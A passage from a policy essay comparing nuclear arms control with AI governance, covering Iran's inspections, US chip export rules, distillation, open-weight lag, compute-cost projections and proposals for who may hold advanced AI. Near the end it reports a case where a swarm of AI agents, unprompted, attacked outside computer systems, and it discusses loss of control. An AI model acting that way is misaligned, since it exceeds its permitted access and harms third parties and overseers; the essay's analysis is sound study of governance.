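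In September 2026 the IAEA referred Iran to the Security Council. On 13 November Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Tehran said it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's objection has some basis, since it was attacked twice during negotiations. But the longer inspectors stay out, the easier it is to move or enrich the uranium unseen, and the stronger the case for another attack will look to Israel.

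### Whether Iran should leave the treaty

Some Iranian politicians want to leave the NPT. *Calls to quit NPT grow in Iran* (Sinaiee, 2026) describes the argument that followed the referral. Supporters of leaving say membership has protected neither Iran's nuclear plants nor its scientists. Some lawmakers drafted a withdrawal bill, but by mid-September it was not on parliament's agenda. President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran was not seeking nuclear weapons and would not have joined the treaty if it were.

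The conservative newspaper Khorasan opposed leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more practical reasons. It argued that inspectors had already lost their access, while Iran still had the legal protection of membership and the support of Russia and China. A formal exit, it said, would end this "useful grey zone" and could give Iran's enemies an excuse to act before Iran had a deterrent. Foad Izadi, a hardline commentator, saw no need to leave unless Iran decided to build a bomb, in which case it could withdraw when it first tested one or just after.

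Izadi's suggestion would break the treaty, which requires three months' notice of withdrawal. But any member close to being able to build a nuclear weapon could reason the same way, and its continued membership would give no warning.

As enforcement, the strikes did more physical damage to Iran's enrichment program than any sanction had, but they also deprived governments of their best source of information about the remaining uranium. The damage will matter more if that uranium is buried beyond reach, or if a new agreement brings the inspectors back. If Iran has kept the uranium and a few hundred working centrifuges, the strikes may have repeated the effect of the attack on Osirak, by giving a government that had stopped short of a bomb much stronger reasons to finish one. Inspectors at Isfahan could resolve much of this uncertainty within weeks.

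### The prediction of 1946

Oppenheimer and his colleagues predicted that inspection would fail if nations owned the plants. They expected evasion, and they thought fear of a cheating rival would push even honest governments into secret programmes.

The possibility that a neighbour had a secret nuclear weapons programme did not lead most governments to start their own. About 190 states have joined the NPT, and since 1991 the IAEA's board has found six in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Of these, only North Korea went on to build a bomb. Inspectors may have missed one or two other programmes, but most governments would still not have started one.

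The board of 1946 was thinking mainly about the United States and the Soviet Union. The treaty it proposed was rejected and has never been tried on two such rivals. Both already had large arsenals when the NPT took effect. Many of the states that accepted inspection had a superpower to protect them or no dangerous enemy. South Korea and Taiwan, which had dangerous enemies and doubts about their protector, started secret programmes and stopped only under American pressure.

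The board was right about where inspection would fail. Iraq's secret plants, Libya's purchases and Natanz all came to light through war, spies or exiles. Iran also supports the board's worry about national enrichment plants.

Under the 1946 plan, Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz would have been a violation as soon as anyone found it, nineteen years before Iran enriched uranium to 60%. That is an advantage over the NPT, under which governments spent those years arguing about what Iran intended. The plan would not have helped with North Korea, where inspectors found the violation in time but other governments had no response they were willing to carry out.

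## Whether computer chips can be controlled as nuclear material is

Training the strongest AI models takes so much computing power that few organisations can pay for it. Anthropic, a leading AI company, spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The specialised chips used for this cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand for them exceeds supply.

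AI developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as computing power, but data and algorithms are easy to copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is therefore the input governments can control best. A large data centre is hard to hide because it holds thousands of chips and uses a great deal of electricity. Officials can stop shipments of hardware, and they can measure computing power and set a threshold for it. A handful of companies dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the making of the machines that print the finest circuits.

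Oppenheimer and his colleagues chose to control uranium in 1946 for much the same reasons, and Sastry and colleagues draw this parallel. Industry turns uranium ore into material for a power station or a bomb, and it turns raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model that may or may not have dangerous abilities. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both involve something physical that an inspector can watch.

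### What 43 works took from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews how scholars have used the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for work in English, and kept 43 works that used a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI. They cover four topics: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

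The 43 works do not agree on a nuclear institution to copy. Many discuss an IAEA for AI, but most of these also stress that software changes quickly and is harder to monitor than uranium. They add that governments disagree about the dangers of AI in a way they did not about the bomb after Hiroshima. The works on domestic safety are more hopeful, because nuclear power and aviation offer tested methods, such as mandatory reporting of accidents and near misses.

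Hatz's main finding is that the comparison is useful for several purposes even if the two technologies are not alike. It provides concepts for thinking about rivalry. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", for example, is an adaptation of mutual assured destruction in which states deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI infrastructure. Failed plans from nuclear history, such as Baruch's, also serve as warnings. And the comparison makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since statesmen once took equally radical ones seriously.

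Hatz is right that a failure can teach something even when the technologies differ. But the fact that a bold idea was once respectable is no evidence that it would work. She also left out works that made no recommendations, so her sample consists of works that found lessons in nuclear history and cannot show how often the comparison misleads people. Supporters of chip controls want to borrow a working method from the nuclear field, and it will work only if chips are enough like uranium.

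### Chips and fissile material compared

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | At least fifteen countries have built enrichment plants | Some steps in manufacture depend on a single company |
| Detectability | Gives off radiation, and enrichment leaves telltale dust | No radiation or dust, but large data centres need a lot of power |
| Whether use consumes it | Yes, each bomb needs new material | No, the same chips can train one model after another |
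| Civilian demand | Mainly power stations, which use lower grades | Much of the economy, on the same chips |
| Ownership | Governments, or companies under close state control | Mostly private companies |
| Whether the product can be copied | No | Yes, as a computer file |

Chips look easier to control than uranium when judged by the number of suppliers. Sastry and colleagues report that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making advanced chips have only one. A government that can persuade that company, or its host country, to restrict sales does not need an agreement among 48 exporters. But buyers who lose their supply have a strong reason to make their own chips. China has not yet caught up, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research showing that it is more exposed than the United States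 to chip supply disruptions.

Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material but easier to count. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that AI has no obvious equivalent of the dust samples that reveal uranium enrichment, and customs officers cannot find chips with a radiation detector. But chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so a data centre that reports honestly should have no discrepancies in its records, unlike a plutonium plant. Baker sketches a system in which inspectors would check that chips reach declared data centres, stay there and keep their original design. He roughly estimates that inspection would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear plants.

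Counting chips is not enough because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, not to the uranium inside it. Each bomb needs its own nuclear material, but a company that has trained a permitted model can use the same chips to train a forbidden one the next month. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips had computed as well as where they were. However, chips go out of date within years, so a smuggled stock soon loses much of its value, whereas plutonium keeps for millennia.

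Baker thinks inspectors could learn what chips have computed from mechanisms built into the chips. Such a mechanism would have to show whether a training run had broken the rules without revealing the developer's data or code, and in 2023 the technology still needed a good deal of research. Three years later, in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) still see no way to measure what an AI model might do as clearly as arms inspectors can measure physical weapons. They give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

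Baker's optimism comes from the record of nuclear inspection. He examined treaties against the spread of the bomb, limits on American and Soviet weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. In each case, the strongest inspection system that states had widely adopted had no known major failure, although weaker earlier versions did fail, as in Iraq before 1991. He concludes that states could reduce the problems of checking an AI treaty to a level they have managed before, if they first develop secure ways to inspect chips and start with a limited system that they can expand. His conclusion applies only to large training runs on specialised chips. It also concerns only catching violators, which was not enough to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

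Limiting chips is expensive because civilian demand for them is so broad. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres were less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, so a government could control them without restricting the chips in phones and games consoles. However, these AI chips have no safe grade, as uranium does. An inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched to 5% or 90%, but the same chips that run a customer-service program could train a model to attack computer networks.

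Private ownership adds to the resistance. After 1946 the American government owned all the fissile material in the country, so no company could complain of lost sales. Fujimoto and Benz list three main differences between AI and nuclear weapons: private leadership, the speed of progress, and the fact that AI is digital. They also write that advances in AI happen in small laboratories and computing clusters, which is hard to reconcile with a single company spending $10 billion in a quarter. Their claim may be true of new ideas, or of narrow military systems that need little compute.

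The difference in the last row of the table weakens the comparison most. Someone who steals the blueprint of a bomb still has to get the uranium. A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can skip the training that needed so many chips. Running a model takes far less compute than training it. Sastry and colleagues concede that nothing in the spread of nuclear weapons resembles the public release of model weights. Limits on chips can therefore keep a capability scarce only while everyone who has it keeps the weights secret.

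### American chip rules since 2022

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 through rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports. The rules have since been both tightened and loosened. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that would have covered chips and some model weights. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

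The following January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China the Nvidia H200 and equivalent or weaker chips. Instead of refusing such sales by default, officials would now consider each one on its merits. In May, however, BIS stated in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) that a licence requirement from 2023 still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

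Chips still got through. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia, which would be 100,000 chips at $30,000 each.

Chinese companies could also use the chips without importing them by renting time on them in data centres abroad, so that only data crossed the border. Uranium enrichment companies sell a service too, but their customers have to take delivery of the uranium, which governments can stop on the way.

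BIS (2026) announced a rule against this kind of remote access in November, and it took effect on the 19th. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips that it knows will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them, very few by the leading companies' standards. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked sites. Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

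The same rule requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights. American controls on chips have therefore become stricter, but the only category written for the models they produce is gone. After little more than two weeks, nobody can yet say how well the limit on remote access works.

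### Distillation and open weights

A developer can also benefit from someone else's chips without renting them. In distillation, the developer puts a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs only an account with the company that runs the stronger model. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models in a joint advisory, The Next Web reported. Distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

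Export officers can do little about distillation, because the stronger model's output leaves the country as ordinary text. The company that runs the model has to spot suspicious accounts itself. Enriched uranium can't be copied in a similar way, since nobody can make a second sample by studying the first. But training a distilled model still takes chips, so limits on chips slow distillation without preventing it.

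Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the lag between these open-weight models and the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how long a new capability stays with its inventors. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well as the open-weight model on a combined index of tests to when the open-weight model's weights were released.

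At the beginning of December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. When its weights were released on 4 November, it was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 64 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier releases that Raschka lists lagged by two to six months.

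Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The secret tests probably measure real ability better, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would mean all these estimates are too short.

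Four years after the first chip rules, a Chinese company released a free model that scored as well as the best model on sale two months earlier. This is strong evidence that the rules, as the United States has applied them, cannot keep a capability out of other countries for long. It is weaker evidence about the effect of strict rules, because Chinese companies could buy some chips legally, rent others and obtain more from smugglers. The gap might have been even shorter without any rules. Test scores also don't measure how many users a company can serve, so a company with few chips may match a rival's best model but be unable to run its own for as many people.

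The economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried about open models. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he argues that the leading companies' models are quickly becoming both smarter and cheaper to run at any given level of performance. That may protect the companies' market share, but it does not make a dangerous capability safer once anyone can download it.

### How long a chip limit would hold

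Tabarrok was commenting on an Epoch AI study that raises a further problem for chip controls. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In a summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) put this at six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing itself.

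In their best-known example, the price fell faster than average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a doctoral-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a fall of more than 700-fold, whereas the average rate would have given about 47-fold. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), found slower falls of between 5-fold and 10-fold a year.

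All these figures are for running a finished model, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes of Epoch AI's figures. A government that wants to stop others from training a dangerous model needs to know how fast the cost of training falls, and that cost may fall much more slowly. Developers can spend more on training a small model to make it cheap to run, which lowers the cost of use but not of training. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, or 3.2-fold a year.

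Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million in compute today, and that chip controls keep an outsider from obtaining more than $10 million worth. If *C* is the cost today, *L* is the outsider's limit and the cost falls by a factor of *r* every year, then

*years until the limit fails = log(C ÷ L) ÷ log(r)*

| Yearly fall in cost | After two years | After four years | A $10 million limit holds for |
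|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold, Roodman, for use | $592,000 | $3,500 | 11 months |
| 10-fold, Gundlach and colleagues, for use | $1 million | $10,000 | 12 months |
| 5-fold, Gundlach and colleagues, for use | $4 million | $160,000 | 17 months |
| 3.2-fold, Ho and colleagues, for training | $10 million | $1 million | 24 months |

The first row assumes that training gets cheaper as fast as use does, which is probably wrong. The last row is the better guide, though it relies on estimates from 2023 or earlier, and progress may have sped up since. Lowering the limit tenfold to $1 million would only double the time in every row. A capability that costs $10 billion today would stay out of reach for about two years and eight months at the fastest rate and six years at the slowest.

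The calculation also assumes that the cost falls steadily and that the limit is set in dollars. Part of the fall in cost comes from better chips. If a government limited the number and quality of chips outsiders could get, they would not benefit from that part of the fall, and the limit would last longer than the table suggests.

The two most important assumptions are that nobody steals the weights and that nobody publishes an equally good model. The second is currently false, because every estimate of the open-weight gap, from two months to ten, is shorter than the shortest time in the table. Today a capability usually stops being scarce because another developer publishes a model that has it, well before training becomes cheap enough for an outsider. Chip limits would have to bind those developers too, or governments would have to stop them from publishing.

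Governments have had much more time with uranium. The technical barrier to centrifuges that Kemp studied lasted for decades, and a bomb still needs kilograms of material. Sastry and colleagues expected compute limits to be less durable. They wrote that such limits may delay the spread of a capability without preventing it, and they wanted those with the most compute to use the delay to prepare defences. If the danger is a model that finds flaws in software, a year might be enough to find and repair the worst of them first. A model that helped someone design a pathogen would be harder to prepare for, because developing vaccines and building the factories to make them takes longer.

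## Who should be allowed to hold the most dangerous AI and other technologies

Every scheme for controlling the bomb has relied on the bomb needing something scarce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that physicists in the 1930s had instead discovered an easy way to release the energy of the atom, such as sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Almost anyone could then have destroyed a city. A government might have banned nuclear physics, but once the method leaked, it would have had to take away people's glass, metal or electricity. Otherwise, the bombings might have continued until nobody could build another bomb from what was left in the ruined cities.

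Bostrom's hypothesis, which he did not set out to prove, is that technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation once it reaches some level, unless civilisation first leaves its present condition. At present, governments can do little to stop people before they act, no authority can govern the whole world, and people's motives vary so widely that a few will want mass destruction.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" by Nick Bostrom describes four dangers, one of which is that bombs become easy to make. Another is that powerful states might gain by striking first with some new weapon. Millions of people might also each profit from something that is ruinous when all of them do it, or researchers might set off a disaster that nobody saw coming. Much of the disagreement about who should have advanced AI comes from people worrying about different dangers. Limiting the technology to a few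 developers would reassure someone who fears terrorists, but it would do little for someone who fears that those developers will lose control of it.

### When there is nothing scarce to guard

A simple sum shows why the number of people with access matters so much. If *N* people are able to carry out an attack, each has a chance *q* of trying in a given year, and the police stop a share *d* of the attempts, then

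*expected attacks per year = N × q × (1 − d)*

If a million people could make Bostrom's easy bomb and one in a million of them attempted an attack each year, the world should expect about one attack a year without policing. To reduce that to one a century, governments would have to cut the number of capable people to 10,000 or stop 99 out of 100 attempts.

Controls on uranium limit how many people can build nuclear weapons without anyone having to watch private citizens. When a dangerous technology requires no scarce material, preventing its misuse depends mostly on policing. Bostrom imagined that this might go as far as making everyone wear a tag fitted with cameras and microphones. He thought mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use could start a pandemic that killed billions, as a comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism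 Forum, points out, though his critics sometimes treat the tags as his recommendation. He did write that the case for surveillance and global governance grows stronger the more likely his vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true.

In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that extreme cases make bad law and that no data show technology moving in this direction. He has a point about evidence. A government that builds a surveillance system to guard against a hypothetical bomb will have that system even if no one ever invents the bomb.

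Governments usually deal with dangerous things by punishing people who misuse them. That fails when the first misuse would be a catastrophe, or when the person responsible doesn't mind dying, so there can be good reason to restrict a technology in advance. But if the technology has no chokepoint, the restriction falls on everybody instead of on a few dozen plants. Such a restriction needs better evidence that the harm would be enormous, that defences could not contain it, and that the restriction would work. The unequal rule in the NPT was defensible where the excluded states were safer under it. A rule against a bomb that was easy to make would have to pass the same test for whole populations, with their loss of privacy counted against it.

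Biology is closer to Bostrom's case than nuclear physics is. In 2016 a Canadian laboratory rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by post, for about $100,000. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons for all its members, but it has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of security agreements, finds that the lack of formal verification allowed members to break it. The Soviet Union did so on a huge scale. The convention was fairer than the NPT because it applied one rule to everyone, but it was much easier to cheat on. The nearest thing to a chokepoint is the companies that make DNA to order, many of which check orders, but this control will weaken as laboratories buy machines to make their own DNA.

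Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) open *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* with a case in which researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to search for toxic molecules and had 40,000 candidates within hours. These included the nerve agent VX and many molecules predicted to be far more toxic. The search removed only one obstacle, because someone would still have to make the chemicals.

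Restricting access to chips can still limit who develops AI, though perhaps not for long. Current proposals for who should develop the strongest systems fall into four groups, and each has a parallel in the nuclear debate.

| Proposal | Who may develop the strongest AI | Nearest nuclear-age position |
|---|---|---|
| International developer | One international body | Oppenheimer's Atomic Development Authority |
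| Halt | Nobody, until there is good reason to think it safe | A ban on the bomb for every state |
| Restricted group | A few states or firms that accept certain rules | The NPT |
| Wide access | Anyone, with stronger defences | Atoms for Peace and, in part, Waltz |

### One international developer

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that company policies and professional norms are not enough to govern AI. Such rules fail when someone gains more from a harmful act than they lose through other people's disapproval. Some writers propose that only one body in the world should develop advanced AI. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made the plainest such proposal in 2023, for a Multinational AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium, or MAGIC. Its member states would forbid all other development of advanced AI and share the benefits among themselves. Forethought, a British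 research group, suggested a looser model in 2025, based on Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964. Intelsat members' votes depended on how much they invested, and the United States began with a majority.

MAGIC would have the main advantage of Oppenheimer's plan. Any large training run outside MAGIC would be a violation, so nobody who found one would have to guess what its owner intended.

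Two of Oppenheimer's supporting arguments, however, do not apply to advanced AI. He wanted to begin with atomic energy because no industry had yet grown up around it. Advanced AI already belongs to companies with customers and investors, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public. He also argued that a government that seized a plant would gain no quick advantage, since it would need a year or more to make enough bombs. A government that seized the consortium's main data centre could have a finished model the same day. In this respect, the data centre is closer to the international stockpile of bombs that Oppenheimer rejected. Encryption and keys divided among several countries might help, but the host country would still have the machines.

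MAGIC leaves aside whether governments would agree to the consortium. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests where they would get stuck. American AI companies would have the same advantage the United States had in 1946, since they would lose little if the arrangement broke down. If the consortium collapsed after two years, their engineers could resume work within weeks, and a Chinese negotiator would notice this. Negotiators could reduce the problem by starting with steps that both sides take on the same day and can reverse equally easily, such as a joint pause in the largest training runs. Baruch's fight over the veto also shows that no voting rule will make the United States or China accept a punishment, so an agreement between them has to rely on early warning and on each side's ability to resume.

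Timing was also a problem in 1946, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme before he received any offer of international control. The companies and governments involved in AI have already been racing for years, so a merger of their projects is harder to imagine than an agreement to limit them.

### A halt for everyone

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

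The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, followed in November with a draft treaty. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, well below what leading models had already used. Anyone with more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running continuously would take about five years to reach the training limit.

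A limit on computing would not be enough by itself, because better methods need less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability fell tenfold every two years, about the rate Ho and colleagues cite for its cost, then after four years a run within the limit could do what had taken 10^26 operations when the treaty began. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that would lead towards superintelligence. Oppenheimer, by contrast, wanted a ban to cover only work that needed significant amounts of nuclear fuel.

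Inspectors would struggle to verify a ban on AI research, much of which takes place in people's heads and on ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests securing AI laboratories' existing algorithms and data, and checking whether the laboratories use only permitted kinds of data. As a second line of defence, governments would stop the spread of models that can themselves do AI research. Even so, governments would know much less about a rival country's researchers than the IAEA knows about that country's uranium.

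A halt to developing superintelligence would resemble the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, since it would apply the same rule to every state. In one respect it would be less demanding for powerful states, because nobody has superintelligence to give up yet, whereas nuclear states would have to destroy weapons they rely on. In that way it is more like an agreement that governments might have reached before the Trinity test, when nobody had a bomb.

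In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His point about authoritarian states is a very good reason for the United States not to stop alone. It has less force against a treaty with inspectors on both sides, since a treaty that worked would also keep China from building AI first. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments as a last step, and he took seriously how hard it would be to verify. He and MIRI therefore both need progress on verification.

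Amodei instead wants a slower pace. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make them safer. As a first experiment, Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model for research on making later models more capable. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had already compared Amodei's position to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks slowing only to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate runaway self-improvement from the capabilities he fears. The waiting periods would then total 84 days,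 far less than a year, although Amodei offered the promise as a small first step and also wants laws to set the pace.

### A restricted group

Most governments that regulate AI chips already practise a form of non-proliferation. In "Chips for Peace" (2024), the American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a fuller version, in which the United States and its allies would regulate their own leading developers, share the benefits with other countries, and coordinate their export controls so that outsiders could not undercut the rules. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, but O'Keefe adds the conditions that Eisenhower's programme lacked.

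*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pairs a "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation treaty for the best chips, with an international agency that would monitor AI development. The aim is to keep the strongest systems from being trained in countries where they are more likely to be unsafe or easy to steal. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related arrangement they call "NPT+". According to Hatz, it would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, set norms for its use and share the benefits, and might need less intrusive inspection than other plans.

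These proposals raise the same dispute over fairness as the NPT. Nye could defend the treaty's inequality because most excluded states were safer under it, and because the five nuclear states had at least promised to negotiate towards disarmament. O'Keefe offers outsiders a share of the benefits and imposes safety rules on members, but he does not ask members to eventually give up their systems.

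China is the bigger difficulty. The NPT worked as well as it did because both superpowers belonged to it and each restrained its own allies. A club of democracies leaves out China, one of the two countries that matter most, much as if the NPT had left out the Soviet Union. Chinese companies are only months behind the leading AI developers.

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals could sabotage a state's bid for dominance with anything from cyberattacks on training runs to physical attacks on data centres. It calls on governments to make this threat stable and to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists. Although the name echoes mutual assured destruction, the scheme works more like Israel's bombing of reactors than like nuclear deterrence. A state would act before its rival had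 finished building the AI, instead of threatening to retaliate after an attack.

Attacks meant to stop nuclear programmes have a poor record. The attack on Osirak drove Iraq into a larger secret programme, and the attacks on Iran left inspectors unable to say where the country's enriched uranium is. Data centres are harder to hide than centrifuges, but a government that expects an attack will try to hide them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, suggests that states agree early to avoid secret projects, for instance by banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Keeping sabotage possible would therefore require states to cooperate quite closely. The agenda treats this arrangement as a possible route to an "Off Switch", with which governments could halt AI development together.

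### When the holders are companies

All the nuclear positions assume that a state holds the dangerous technology, but the strongest AI models belong to companies, which decide who may use them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a summit in Barbados in November 2026 that power was moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons", as reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

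A company can also let customers use a model over the internet while keeping the weights on its own machines, where staff can watch for misuse and cut off access. Oppenheimer's Authority would have done something similar by leasing denatured fuel to national power stations. In both cases the customer may get more than the owner intended, by extracting plutonium from the fuel or by training a rival model on the original's answers.

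Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models, according to the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article, which cites more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, including a research version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician used to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Some employees want to keep future models for internal use, and others think training should stop.

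Restricting models to internal use would leave them with two or three companies, a much smaller group than the nuclear powers and one bound by no treaty. This would keep the models away from criminals but do much less to prevent loss of control. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Amodei's main example of loss of control is an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents, unprompted, attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible. Restricting possession was never meant to deal with this danger, because nuclear weapons don't act on their own.

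Internal use would also leave the companies with the benefits. In one idea Mills describes, the companies would keep the models and sell products built with them for science and business. An excluded country would then depend on the goodwill of a foreign company and on what that company's government allowed.

Amodei proposes overseeing AI companies by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which he compares to supervisors working inside banks. Anthropic has begun doing this, and he wants governments to require it of other companies. These evaluators could see far more than the IAEA's visiting inspectors do, but a company that invites them can also ask them to leave unless the law forbids it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman favour limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insist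 that building smarter AI must continue.

Some companies disagree. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, and the agreement that President Trump reached with a number of executives in September relies mainly on self-regulation. A voluntary limit has the weakness that Emery-Xu and colleagues identified, because the company that ignores it gains the most. Governments could fix this by making the limit law. Enforcing a law on companies is easier than policing states, since a court can fine a company or have its directors arrested. Einstein wanted a world government so that someone could enforce the law on individuals. The American and Chinese governments can already do so with AI companies, though each will hesitate while the other's companies are free to continue.

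### Wide access and stronger defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think it is a mistake to search for a trustworthy holder of AI. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt new tools. They consider non-proliferation nearly impossible to enforce, since the knowledge is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that non-proliferation would concentrate AI in a few hands, so that one flaw or theft could affect everyone. They would rather make society more resilient, meaning better at blocking attacks and recovering from them. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, so they would put the defence in email filters and browsers.

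Advocates of open weights also argue that open models would keep a few companies from controlling AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made this argument in 2024, adding that open models would spread AI's benefits, though he later became more cautious about what Meta would release. Smaller countries make a similar argument. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of chips so that poorer countries could do this.

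Mottley also wants governments to have a "kill switch" that cuts off a foreign company's models in an emergency. That is possible when the company runs the model, but a government cannot cut off copies that people have downloaded. A country that wants both independence from foreign companies and protection from misuse will have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

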